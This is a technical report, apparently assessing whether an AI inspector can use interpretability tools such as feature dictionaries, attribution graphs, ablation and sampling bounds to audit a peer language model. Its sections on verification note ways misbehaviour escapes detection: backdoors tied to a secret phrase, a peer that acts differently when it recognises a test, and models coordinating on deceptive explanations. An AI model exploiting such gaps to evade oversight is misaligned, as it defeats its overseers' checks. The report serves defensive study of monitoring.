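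Features with no clear meaning can also score well. Kim and colleagues compared scores with careful judgements of 233 features from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. When they used score thresholds alone, they classified 58% of the features that fired on unrelated passages as well explained. Based on the judgements of their three researchers, only 45% to 51% of the dictionary's 16,384 features were well explained. That range is rough because each researcher judged about 100 features in full, and a classifier extended the judgements to the rest, often inaccurately. Most of the failures they found came from features with no coherent pattern, which a better explainer could not fix.

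### What a feature does to the output

An explanation built from the passages on which a feature fires may leave out what the feature makes the model do. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that pushes a model towards words about reputation, though the passages that activate it have no simple description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business competition and pushes the model towards words about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that this feature stands for ideas such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

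One study tested whether an explanation predicts a feature's effect by amplifying the feature and asking a judge model to use the explanation to pick the resulting text out of three sets. Explanations based on the model's output generally did better on this test, while those based on passages where the feature fires were better at predicting when it fires. Combining the two worked best on both tests.

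Vocabulary projection, the simplest output-based method, compares a feature's writing direction with the direction of each token in the model's vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP per feature, so one H100 could do it for a billion features in about an hour. Having a language model turn each list of tokens into a sentence would take more compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activate apparently dead features, which could help with features too rare to appear in a sample.

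Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only weights to describe features, without sample text or a second language model. They compared each feature's reading direction with the model's input tokens, and its writing direction with what the next layer's attention looks for. They counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and stood out from the rest. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, and a language model acting as judge mostly agreed with the classification. The exact share depends on thresholds they chose. It was lowest in the middle layers, where an inspector would most want to read the model's reasoning. Weight-based descriptions take little compute and can therefore supplement explanations from text, but they can't replace them.

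### What wrong labels do to later steps

Wrong explanations can lead an inspector to misread an attribution graph, but they don't change its arrows, which come from the model and the dictionary. If 90% of explanations were right and errors were independent, the chance that all 20 important features in a graph were explained correctly would be only 12% (0.9^20). Errors probably aren't independent, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much they distort the reading of real graphs.

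Searching the explanations for danger would also produce false alarms and could miss dangerous features. If 0.1% of a billion harmless features had explanations that mentioned deception, the inspector would have a million false alarms to check. A feature that represented a plan to deceive might have a harmless-sounding explanation and be missed. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive explanations, which matters if the inspector uses copies of the peer to explain the features.

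An inspector can use the cheap explanations as an index and explain a feature again, more carefully, before acting on it, which limits the harm from inaccurate explanations. Running the iterative agent with GPT-5.4 on 1,000 features from a suspicious set of graphs would cost about $400.

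## Tracing attribution graphs across many inputs

Once the features have explanations, an inspector can build attribution graphs, each covering one input, to trace how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. A complete graph for a short prompt to Kimi K2 would take about two minutes on one H100. Long prompts take far more compute, and an exhaustive analysis needs graphs for very many prompts.

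### Building one graph

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B shows the model reaching "Austin" through features for Texas. The nodes of such a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes for the computation that the dictionary of features doesn't capture.

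Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation, a step in which each layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size. After freezing, each feature's score is a simple weighted sum of what earlier nodes wrote.
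4. Run one backward pass for each active feature and each likely next token, to find which earlier nodes contributed to it.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

edge(s → t) = (strength of s) × w(s → t)

The value of w is the dot product of t's reading direction with the direction that s writes, after the latter is carried through the residual stream and the frozen attention to the place where t reads. When s is a CLT feature, w sums the contributions from every layer that s writes to before t's layer. The edges into a feature sum to its score before the threshold is applied.

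Suppose a feature for Austin has a score of 10. A Texas feature with strength 4 and w = 1.5 contributes 6, a feature for capital cities contributes 3, an error node contributes 2, and a feature for other Texan cities contributes −1.

One backward pass finds all four contributions. It starts from the target's reading direction and works back through the frozen model. At every earlier layer and token, it gives the direction that would raise the target's score most. The edge from an earlier feature is the dot product of that direction with the feature's writing direction, multiplied by the feature's strength. The method therefore needs one pass per target rather than one per pair. An older approach, which Hanna and colleagues describe, switches off one feature at a time and reruns the model. That also takes one run per feature, but it measures only the feature's total effect on the output.

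Pruning requires a measure of how much each node affects the output, including through intermediate nodes. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and converts each edge's size to a share of the total input to its target node. In the example, the sizes add up to 12, so the Texas feature supplies 50% of the Austin feature's input. If the word "Dallas" supplies 80% of the Texas feature's input, then 40% of the Austin feature's input comes from "Dallas" through the Texas feature. A node's influence is the sum of its contributions to the output over all routes. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence.

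Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one test prompt, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but it comes after the backward passes, so it saves no compute in tracing.

### The compute for one graph of Kimi K2

The replacement for an 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied had 88 active features per token on average, counting all layers together. With 100 per token, a 100-token prompt has 10,000 active features, and each needs its own backward pass. A backward pass takes about 4 operations per active parameter in training, but tracing leaves the weights alone, so a pass should take about 2, the same as running the model forwards:

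100 tokens × 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP = 6.5 × 10^12 FLOP per pass

10,000 passes × 6.5 × 10^12 = 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or about two minutes on one H100

This is an upper estimate of the compute. A pass that starts from a feature in layer 20 involves only the layers below it and the tokens up to that point, perhaps half the layers and half the tokens on average. The pass also skips the MLP layers, which the transcoder features replace. In Kimi K2, the MLP experts that run on a token hold roughly three quarters of the active weights. Together, these savings could reduce the compute by a factor of 16, to about eight seconds per graph.

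Other factors raise the figure. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token, which would more than double the number of passes. If the inspector used a separate transcoder for each of Kimi K2's 61 layers, with 100 active features in each, it would need 61 times as many passes, or more than two H100-hours for one short prompt. The chips may also run well below half their peak speed. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because of the expense of generating them, which suggests that each graph takes more compute in practice than the arithmetic implies. Two H100-minutes per short prompt is a reasonable working figure.

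An attribution graph explains one output token. Explaining the other likely next tokens takes only one extra backward pass for each, because the edges between features are the same for every output. With ten candidates at each position, this adds about 10% to the work.

Long prompts are much more expensive. A prompt that is ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and each backward pass covers ten times as many tokens. The compute grows with the square of the prompt's length n:

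FLOP = 100 × n × n × 6.5 × 10^10

Tracing a 10,000-token transcript, an ordinary length for an AI agent, therefore takes 10,000 times as much compute as tracing a 100-token prompt. This is about 360 H100-hours, or 15 days on one chip. The table of edges between the transcript's million features would have 10^12 entries and take up 4 TB at 4 bytes per entry.

### Following only the most influential nodes

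Adaptive tracing avoids most of this work. It starts from the likely next tokens and finds the nodes that contributed to them. It then ranks those nodes by their estimated influence on the output, runs backward passes for the highest-ranked, updates the estimates and repeats until it reaches a preset number of nodes. It treats unexplored nodes as errors. Because the limit is fixed, the number of passes doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, so compute grows linearly with prompt length instead of quadratically.

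The table compares full tracing with a limit of 4,096 nodes, a setting that researchers at Meta have used.

| Prompt length | Full tracing: passes | Full tracing: time on one H100 | Limit of 4,096 nodes: time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10,000 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 3.6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 million | 15 days | 1.5 hours |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 million | 4 years | 15 hours |

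At 100 tokens, the limit covers about 40% of the active features, and at 10,000 tokens it covers 0.4%. Nobody knows how many nodes a long transcript needs. A model that answers a question about one paragraph of a long document may use few of the features on the other pages, so a few thousand nodes could be enough. But the graph would be poor if the answer depended on small contributions from thousands of tokens. The ranking also favours the nodes that most influenced the output. A feature that checks for a trigger phrase has little influence on the answer when the phrase is absent, so adaptive tracing would probably leave it out.

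The totals depend on how many inputs the inspector wants to cover.

| Number of prompts | 100 tokens each, full tracing | 100 tokens each, 4,096 nodes | 10,000 tokens each, 4,096 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36,000 H100-hours (2% of the compute used to train Kimi K2) | 15,000 (0.9%) | 1.5 million (about 90%) |
| 1 billion | 36 million (21 times) | 15 million (9 times) | 1.5 billion (about 900 times) |

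Tracing a million short graphs is feasible, but they would cover only 100 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have about a 10% chance of appearing in at least one of them. A billion short graphs would contain it about 100 times, but would take 21 times the compute used to train the model.

Tracing a 100-token prompt takes about 10,000 times as much compute as running the model on it, so an inspector can run the model on a huge amount of text, record which features are active, and trace only the prompts with features or combinations of features it has not yet traced. This helps cover the features in the dictionary, but it can't reveal a mechanism that no prompt in the text triggers.

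### Reading the graphs

Tracing attribution graphs takes little compute compared with the human work of reading them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per graph, reading a million graphs would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work.

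Many graphs also provide little insight. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short, simple prompts. If the same share held for an inspector's million graphs, about 250,000 would give a good explanation and the rest a partial or useless one.

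An AI inspector could read much faster. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A list of 20,000 edges, at about ten tokens each, would be 200,000 tokens long. Reading it would take 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 26 seconds of H100 time. Reading a million such graphs would take about 7,000 H100-hours, a fifth of the compute for tracing them. Reasoning at length about each graph would take more.

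It is less clear that an AI could read the graphs well. Much of the human effort goes into grouping similar features into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. In a graph for the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar writing directions or similar connections, but no automated method produced all the groupings they needed. The right grouping depends on the prompt, since the difference between "digital" and "DIGITAL" could matter on another input. Hanna and colleagues also describe feature annotation and grouping as highly manual. AI models have become far more capable since both papers appeared in 2025, so grouping may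 be a smaller obstacle for a current model.

### What graphs of whole datasets have revealed

The best evidence on large-scale tracing comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026), which tested whether attribution graphs can reveal mistakes in a model's reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solved logic puzzles, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems step by step. The datasets contained about 291,000 steps, each labelled correct or incorrect and each with its own graph.

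The researchers reduced each of these graphs to a list of statistics instead of reading it. The statistics included the number of active features, the average influence of the nodes, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

On arithmetic, the classifier ranked a random incorrect step above a random correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that didn't use graphs and 50% for guessing. On school maths problems, the classifier's figure was 70% and the best other method's was 63%. In one arithmetic problem, the graph showed an overactive multiplication feature, and switching it off corrected the answer.

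The graphs therefore contain information about errors, but the classifier would be poorly suited to inspecting a model. To catch 95% of the incorrect arithmetic steps, it also had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Because only 1.2% of the steps were incorrect, that meant about 30 false alarms for each mistake it caught. The patterns also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on school maths problems, worse than the best method without graphs. Similarly, a classifier trained to detect deception in the graphs of one task might fail to detect it in another.

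The node limit of 4,096 features per graph may have weakened the results, because the transcoders allowed up to 4,096 active features on a single token (128 at each of 32 layers).

Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much compute to be a practical verifier. Assuming 200 tokens of context per step, the 291,000 graphs would take about 2,000 H100-hours by the arithmetic used here, and about 9,000 for Kimi K2. An inspector could use that much compute before handing over control of something valuable, but a company could not check every reasoning step of a deployed model this way.

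### Combining graphs into mechanisms

An exhaustive analysis needs mechanisms that hold across inputs. Hanna and colleagues write that researchers still don't know how to combine the circuits for individual inputs into one coherent mechanism for a task. They add that nobody had used circuits to systematically study safety-relevant behaviour such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and that the existing work consisted of case studies.

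Feature splitting is one reason that combining graphs is hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none. Each relevant feature was active on only some of the prompts. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and an inspector that compared them feature by feature would count two mechanisms. Features also became less general as the CLT grew, so a larger dictionary makes this problem worse, although it covers rarer concepts.

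Inactive features cause a different problem, because an attribution graph shows only the features that are active on its input. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. When the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the key event is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Tracing a pair takes only twice the compute of tracing one prompt, but the inspector has to know which prompts to compare. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. On a 100-token prompt, that takes 10,000 extra runs of the model, about as many as a full graph takes.

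### Reading connections directly from the weights

Features also have connections that don't depend on any input, which Ameisen and colleagues call global weights. The simplest version, the virtual weight, leaves out attention and covers only the direct route through the residual stream:

V(s → t) = (sum of the directions s writes before t's layer) · (t's reading direction)

Computing these weights requires no prompts. A CLT with 30 million features has about 4.5 × 10^14 pairs in which one feature could feed another. Each pair's dot product takes 2 × 7,168 FLOP in Kimi K2, so computing all of them would take about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than four H100-hours. Storing the results would take about 1.8 petabytes. A CLT with a billion features would need about 4,000 H100-hours and 2,000 petabytes.

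Interpreting the table would take far more compute, about ten times what it took to train Kimi K2, even at one token of reasoning per pair. The inspector would have to discard nearly all the pairs first, and the size of a weight is a poor guide to which pairs to keep.

Superposition makes the directions of unrelated features overlap, and this interference gives them connections that the model may never use. Two random directions in a space of 7,168 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.012. Among 30 million random directions, several hundred would have a similarity above 0.05 to any given feature by chance. Real features aren't random, but the same crowding makes it hard to distinguish weak connections that the model uses from strong ones that it doesn't.

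Ameisen and colleagues found suggestive evidence of interference in their 18-layer model. Many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying a game's name connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in those tokens. Some of those pairs might be active together in other text, so this does not prove interference.

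Their remedy multiplies each virtual weight by the source feature's average strength when the target is active, and tokens where the target is more active count more in that average. Suppose a frisbee feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a game feature and an average strength of 4 when the game feature is active. The adjusted weight is 2. An unrelated feature with a virtual weight of 0.8 has an adjusted weight of zero if it is never active at the same time as the game feature. When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by adjusted weight, many more of them made sense.

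The adjustment also hides connections that an inspector would want to find. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, their connection gets a score of zero because the two are never active together. A connection that the model uses only after a secret phrase also gets a score of zero if the phrase isn't in the sample. Some very small virtual weights get high scores only because the features they connect are often active together.

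Restricting the analysis to a narrow task works better. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among those features were interpretable. Features for particular numbers fed "lookup" features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which fed features for sums that end in 5. An inspector could analyse a model this way one domain at a time, but most domains, including deception, have no complete list of inputs.

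Virtual weights also miss every connection that runs through attention. To include them, the inspector would need a separate table for each attention head and an explanation of when that head moves information. Chains of several heads would add more tables and explanations.

### Estimating circuits from recorded activations

An inspector can also estimate connections statistically, without backward passes. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduce CircuitLasso, which predicts the strength of each feature at one layer as a weighted sum of the feature strengths at an earlier layer. Here Z₁ and Z₂ hold the recorded strengths at the two layers over many inputs, and A holds the weights. The method chooses A to make this quantity small:

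‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A)

The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the estimated connections. The result is one circuit for the whole dataset. Multiplying its weights by the feature strengths on a particular prompt gives a version of the circuit for that prompt.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. It got an average of 3.2 connections wrong per circuit in 16 seconds, while the best alternative, which uses backward passes, got 3.0 wrong in 49 seconds. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections. The speed advantage was larger on Gemma 2 9B, where the test was to find and remove features that made a classifier of people's professions depend on gender. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and a method based on interventions took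 908, with similar accuracy. However, this test involved features at a single layer, and they traced a full circuit through several layers only in GPT-2 small.

Two features can also rise and fall together without either causing the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. The researchers attribute this link to words that often occur in the same sentences, and they warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. An inspector could mistake a false connection between a harmless feature and one for deception for evidence that the model is plotting.

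CircuitLasso's compute grows with the number of tokens and the square of the number of features per layer. A CLT for Kimi K2 with 30 million features has about 490,000 per layer. With 10 million tokens, one round of fitting between two layers would take about five H100-hours, and 100 rounds for all 60 pairs of neighbouring layers would take about 32,000 H100-hours. With a billion features per layer, a single round for one pair would take about 22 million H100-hours, unless the method skipped inactive features. Most features in a dictionary that large would also be too rare to appear in 10 million tokens.

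For large dictionaries, it may be better to use backward passes more selectively. One pass gives every direct input to one feature on one passage, so the inspector doesn't need a full graph to learn what feeds that feature. For each feature, it could run one pass on each of ten passages it saved for explaining that feature. With 100-token passages, this would take about 1,100 H100-hours for 30 million features and 36,000 for a billion, the latter being about 2% of the compute used to train Kimi K2. Because the connections would come from the model's actual activity, they would exclude interference between features that are never active together and include inhibition wherever it weakened a feature without silencing it. This scheme is hypothetical, and ten passages per feature could easily miss a connection that the model uses only rarely.

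## Verifying the circuits

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so an inspector still has to check that the model itself works the same way. The inspector can change features and see how the model responds, test enough inputs to put an upper bound on how often an explanation fails, or prove that a claim holds for every possible input. For a 100-token prompt to Kimi K2, switching off each node of a pruned graph in turn takes about a second on one H100. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in a billion conversations takes about 110,000 H100-hours. Researchers have proved guarantees about circuits only in networks millions of times smaller than Kimi K2.

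### Changing features

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means setting a feature to zero at one token and running the rest of the model as usual. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which Claude completes with "Sacramento". They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, as one would expect if the model worked out the answer in steps.

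Activation patching replaces a feature's value with its value on a different prompt. Suppose an inspector thinks a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas because a Texas feature is active. The inspector can run the model on the same question about Oakland, record the values of the Texas and California features, and insert them into the Dallas run. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to Sacramento. Setting a feature to zero, as ablation does, can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and patching avoids this problem.

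Each ablation or patch takes one run of the model. The table gives estimates for a 100-token prompt to Kimi K2 with 10,000 active features, at 6.5 × 10^12 FLOP per run.

| Test | Runs | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off each of the 55 nodes in a pruned graph | 55 | 0.7 seconds |
| Switch off every pair of those nodes | 1,485 | 19 seconds |
| Switch off every active feature | 10,000 | 2 minutes |
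| Switch off every combination of 20 features | 1 million | 4 hours |
| Switch off every combination of 40 features | 1.1 trillion | 4 million hours |

Testing a billion features one at a time, on ten passages of 100 tokens each, would take only about 36,000 H100-hours, or 2% of the compute used to train Kimi K2. Testing every combination of features would take far more, because each additional feature doubles the number of runs. Combinations matter because two features can each be able to produce the same answer. Switching off either one alone then changes nothing, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

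### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every feature at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each number in the activations changed slightly. For ablation, the estimate is:

contribution of a feature ≈ f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's strength, d is the direction it writes and g is the gradient at that layer. One forward and one backward pass give g, and each feature then takes one dot product. A common variant, according to Yin and colleagues, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per input. Either way, the estimate for a short prompt to Kimi K2 takes a few hundredths of a second, while ablating every feature takes two minutes.

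Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the attribution estimates and the ablation effects in their case studies. In the Bryant example, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. A feature's activity predicted its importance much less well. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Depending on the alternative answer used for comparison, both methods could also find features for trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, the methods mainly found features related to the model's output or to low-level details of the input.

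Attribution can miss an important feature because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a later step outputs 1 when its input is above 1 and 0 otherwise, and a feature raises that input from 0 to 5. At 5, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. But removing the feature would cut the output from 1 to 0. An inspector can use attribution to choose which features to ablate, as Templeton and colleagues often did, but a low estimate doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant.

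### How well interventions have confirmed the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the underlying model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful but imperfect guide to what an intervention will do.

A test of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 shows the typical mix of success and failure. In the graph, one path computes the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. That is consistent with the model still placing the sum in the nineties but now adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from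 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

Some of the researchers' choices made it easier for a graph to pass. They usually reversed a feature's strength, which is a larger change than setting it to zero. In their main example, they also chose the range of layers in which each change had the largest effect on the output. And they held the attention patterns fixed, so an intervention could not reveal a feature's effect on attention. An inspector could let attention respond with the same compute per run, but the results would be harder to compare with a graph that leaves attention out.

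### Causal scrubbing

Ablating one feature tests one part of an explanation, whereas causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the whole explanation at once. The inspector first writes down what each part of the circuit depends on, then replaces each part's activity with activity from another input that should be equivalent, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activity from unrelated inputs. The explanation passes if the model still performs about as well as before.

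In the Dallas example, the explanation might be that the Texas feature depends only on whether the city is in Texas. The inspector would replace the Texas feature's activity with its activity on a prompt about Houston, and the activity of features outside the circuit with their activity on a recipe, for example. If the model no longer answers "Austin", the explanation is missing something, such as a feature that represents Dallas and affects the answer without going through the Texas feature.

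These tests take little compute. For a circuit of 55 parts, each test needs up to 55 runs on other inputs and one run with all the replacements. Ten thousand tests with 100-token prompts would take about two H100-hours on Kimi K2.

Passing a verification test doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because the score is an average over the inputs tested. If a model follows a hidden instruction on one input in a million, an explanation that leaves out the instruction will score almost perfectly.

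Other standard tests have gaps too. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examines a widely used set of tests for whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour, includes everything relevant and has no unnecessary parts. It constructs circuits that pass all of the tests but contain smaller circuits that also pass.

A network can also have more than one correct circuit for the same behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an output that always equals x₂. One component holds x₂, two hold x₁, two hold "x₁ differs from x₂", and one is always "no". The output combines all six with exclusive-or, in which two identical values cancel. The component holding x₂ gives the right output by itself, and so does an x₁ component paired with a "differs" component. An inspector that found the pair first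 would see that neither component works without the other, and might conclude that the network needs x₁ to compute x₂.

### Sampling enough inputs

Interventions show that an explanation holds on particular inputs. To estimate how often a peer misbehaves, or how often an explanation fails, the inspector can test a random sample. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs are all clean is:

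(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random samples all miss it is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs on less than a fraction p of inputs therefore takes about 3/p random samples with no occurrences. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 3 billion samples.

The table estimates the compute for Kimi K2, assuming that each sample is a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

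| Rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | H100-hours | Share of Kimi K2's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 110 | 0.0065% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 110,000 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 110 million | 65 times |

Real runs would take longer, because models write more slowly than they read. The inspector also has to judge each conversation, which doubles the compute if a copy of Kimi K2 reads all of them. For agents, whose transcripts are often 10,000 tokens long, every figure is ten times higher.

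Greater confidence takes little extra compute. Going from 95% to 99.9% raises the number of samples from 3/p to 6.9/p. The inspector can check many claims on the same samples. To be 95% confident in a million claims together, it needs about 17/p samples, less than six times as many as for one claim, provided the samples test every claim.

The compute also falls if the inspector knows which kind of request to check. Suppose it is concerned only with what a peer does when moving money, and one request in a thousand involves money. A misbehaviour that occurs only in those requests, and once in a billion requests overall, occurs once in a million requests that involve money. The inspector then needs 3 million samples of those requests instead of 3 billion samples of all requests.

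A peer that passes the test can still fail. If it handles a billion requests a day, a limit of one failure per billion requests allows about one failure a day.

### Inputs that the sample leaves out

The 3/p rule applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the sample. It also assumes that the peer behaves the same way during the test as it does later, which fails if the peer can distinguish the test from later use. Suppose a peer misbehaves only after a secret phrase that appears nowhere in ordinary text. Three billion ordinary conversations would almost certainly all be clean, and the rule would correctly give a tiny rate of misbehaviour for such conversations. Anyone who knew the phrase could still trigger the misbehaviour every time.

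Testing a program on sample inputs can miss parts of the input that affect its decisions. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a program that recognises handwritten digits from sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all of the program's decisions on 510 test images, but fifteen were needed across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and that the program classifies differently.

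The classifier is a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the blocks. Each path through the tree covers a group of inputs with the same answer, so Simas only had to compare the groups with one another instead of running the tree on 4.3 billion inputs. This method does not directly apply to a language model, which has no such list of groups.

### Which circuit problems are intractable

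A guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, and theory gives reason to doubt that such a guarantee is possible for networks in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines circuit search as a set of precise problems and analyzes how hard each one is. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons and defines a circuit as a subset of the neurons, so its results apply most directly to neuron-level analysis of the MLPs in a language model.

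A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². An NP-hard problem has no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

| Problem | For a known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
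| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Check that the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given group | coNP-complete, but feasible for a small group | coNP-hard, but feasible for a small group and few input neurons |
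| Find a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Unknown |

An answer to an NP-complete problem is hard to find but easy to check. An inspector can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Over all inputs, even checking the circuit is hard, because the inspector has to show that no input makes it disagree with the network. Counting problems (#P) are generally harder still.

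Adolfi and colleagues tried the usual ways around such results, and most of them failed. These problems remain intractable in general even if the search is restricted to shallow networks or small circuits, or if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible or a method that is sometimes wrong. Standard solvers for NP-complete problems, which often work well in practice, could help with several of the single-input versions, but not with the hardest versions that cover all inputs.

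In practice, "intractable" means that the time needed can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. In the earlier estimate for switching off combinations of features, going from 20 features to 40 raised the compute from 4 H100-hours to 4 million. The results don't show how long any particular case takes.

A circuit's exact size may not matter to an inspector, since a circuit with some superfluous parts is harder to read but can still be a true account of the model. The inspector most needs the verification to cover all inputs, which is harder because none of the problems in the right-hand column has a general polynomial-time method.

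### What the easy problems give an inspector

Adolfi and colleagues efficiently solved only one search problem in the table, that of finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one essential component, though all the others may be superfluous. The method puts the components in a row and removes the first half. If the output stays the same, it removes more, and if the output changes, it restores some. It halves the search range each time, so it soon finds a point where removing one more component changes the output. That component is essential, and it forms a sufficient circuit together with the components after it.

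Hadad and colleagues define stricter versions and give a method for each. The compute needed for 10,000 active features on a 100-token prompt to Kimi K2 varies greatly.

| What the method guarantees about the circuit | Runs needed | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One component is essential | 14 | 0.2 seconds |
| Removing any single component breaks it | Up to 50 million | 180 hours |
| No smaller circuit exists | Up to 2^10,000 by exhaustive search | Not feasible |

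If adding components to a working circuit can never break it, a single pass of 10,000 runs, or about two minutes, produces a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without breaking it. Under ordinary tests, adding components can sometimes break a circuit. A stricter test requires the circuit to agree with the network over a whole range of inputs and of values for the missing components. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on those ranges, adding components never breaks a circuit that passes this test.

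According to Adolfi and colleagues, popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output, are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why such methods often give interesting results and why their circuits can fail on new inputs.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues built such a test with a neural-network verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output over a continuous range of inputs. They join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same image. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any pixel changes within a small range.

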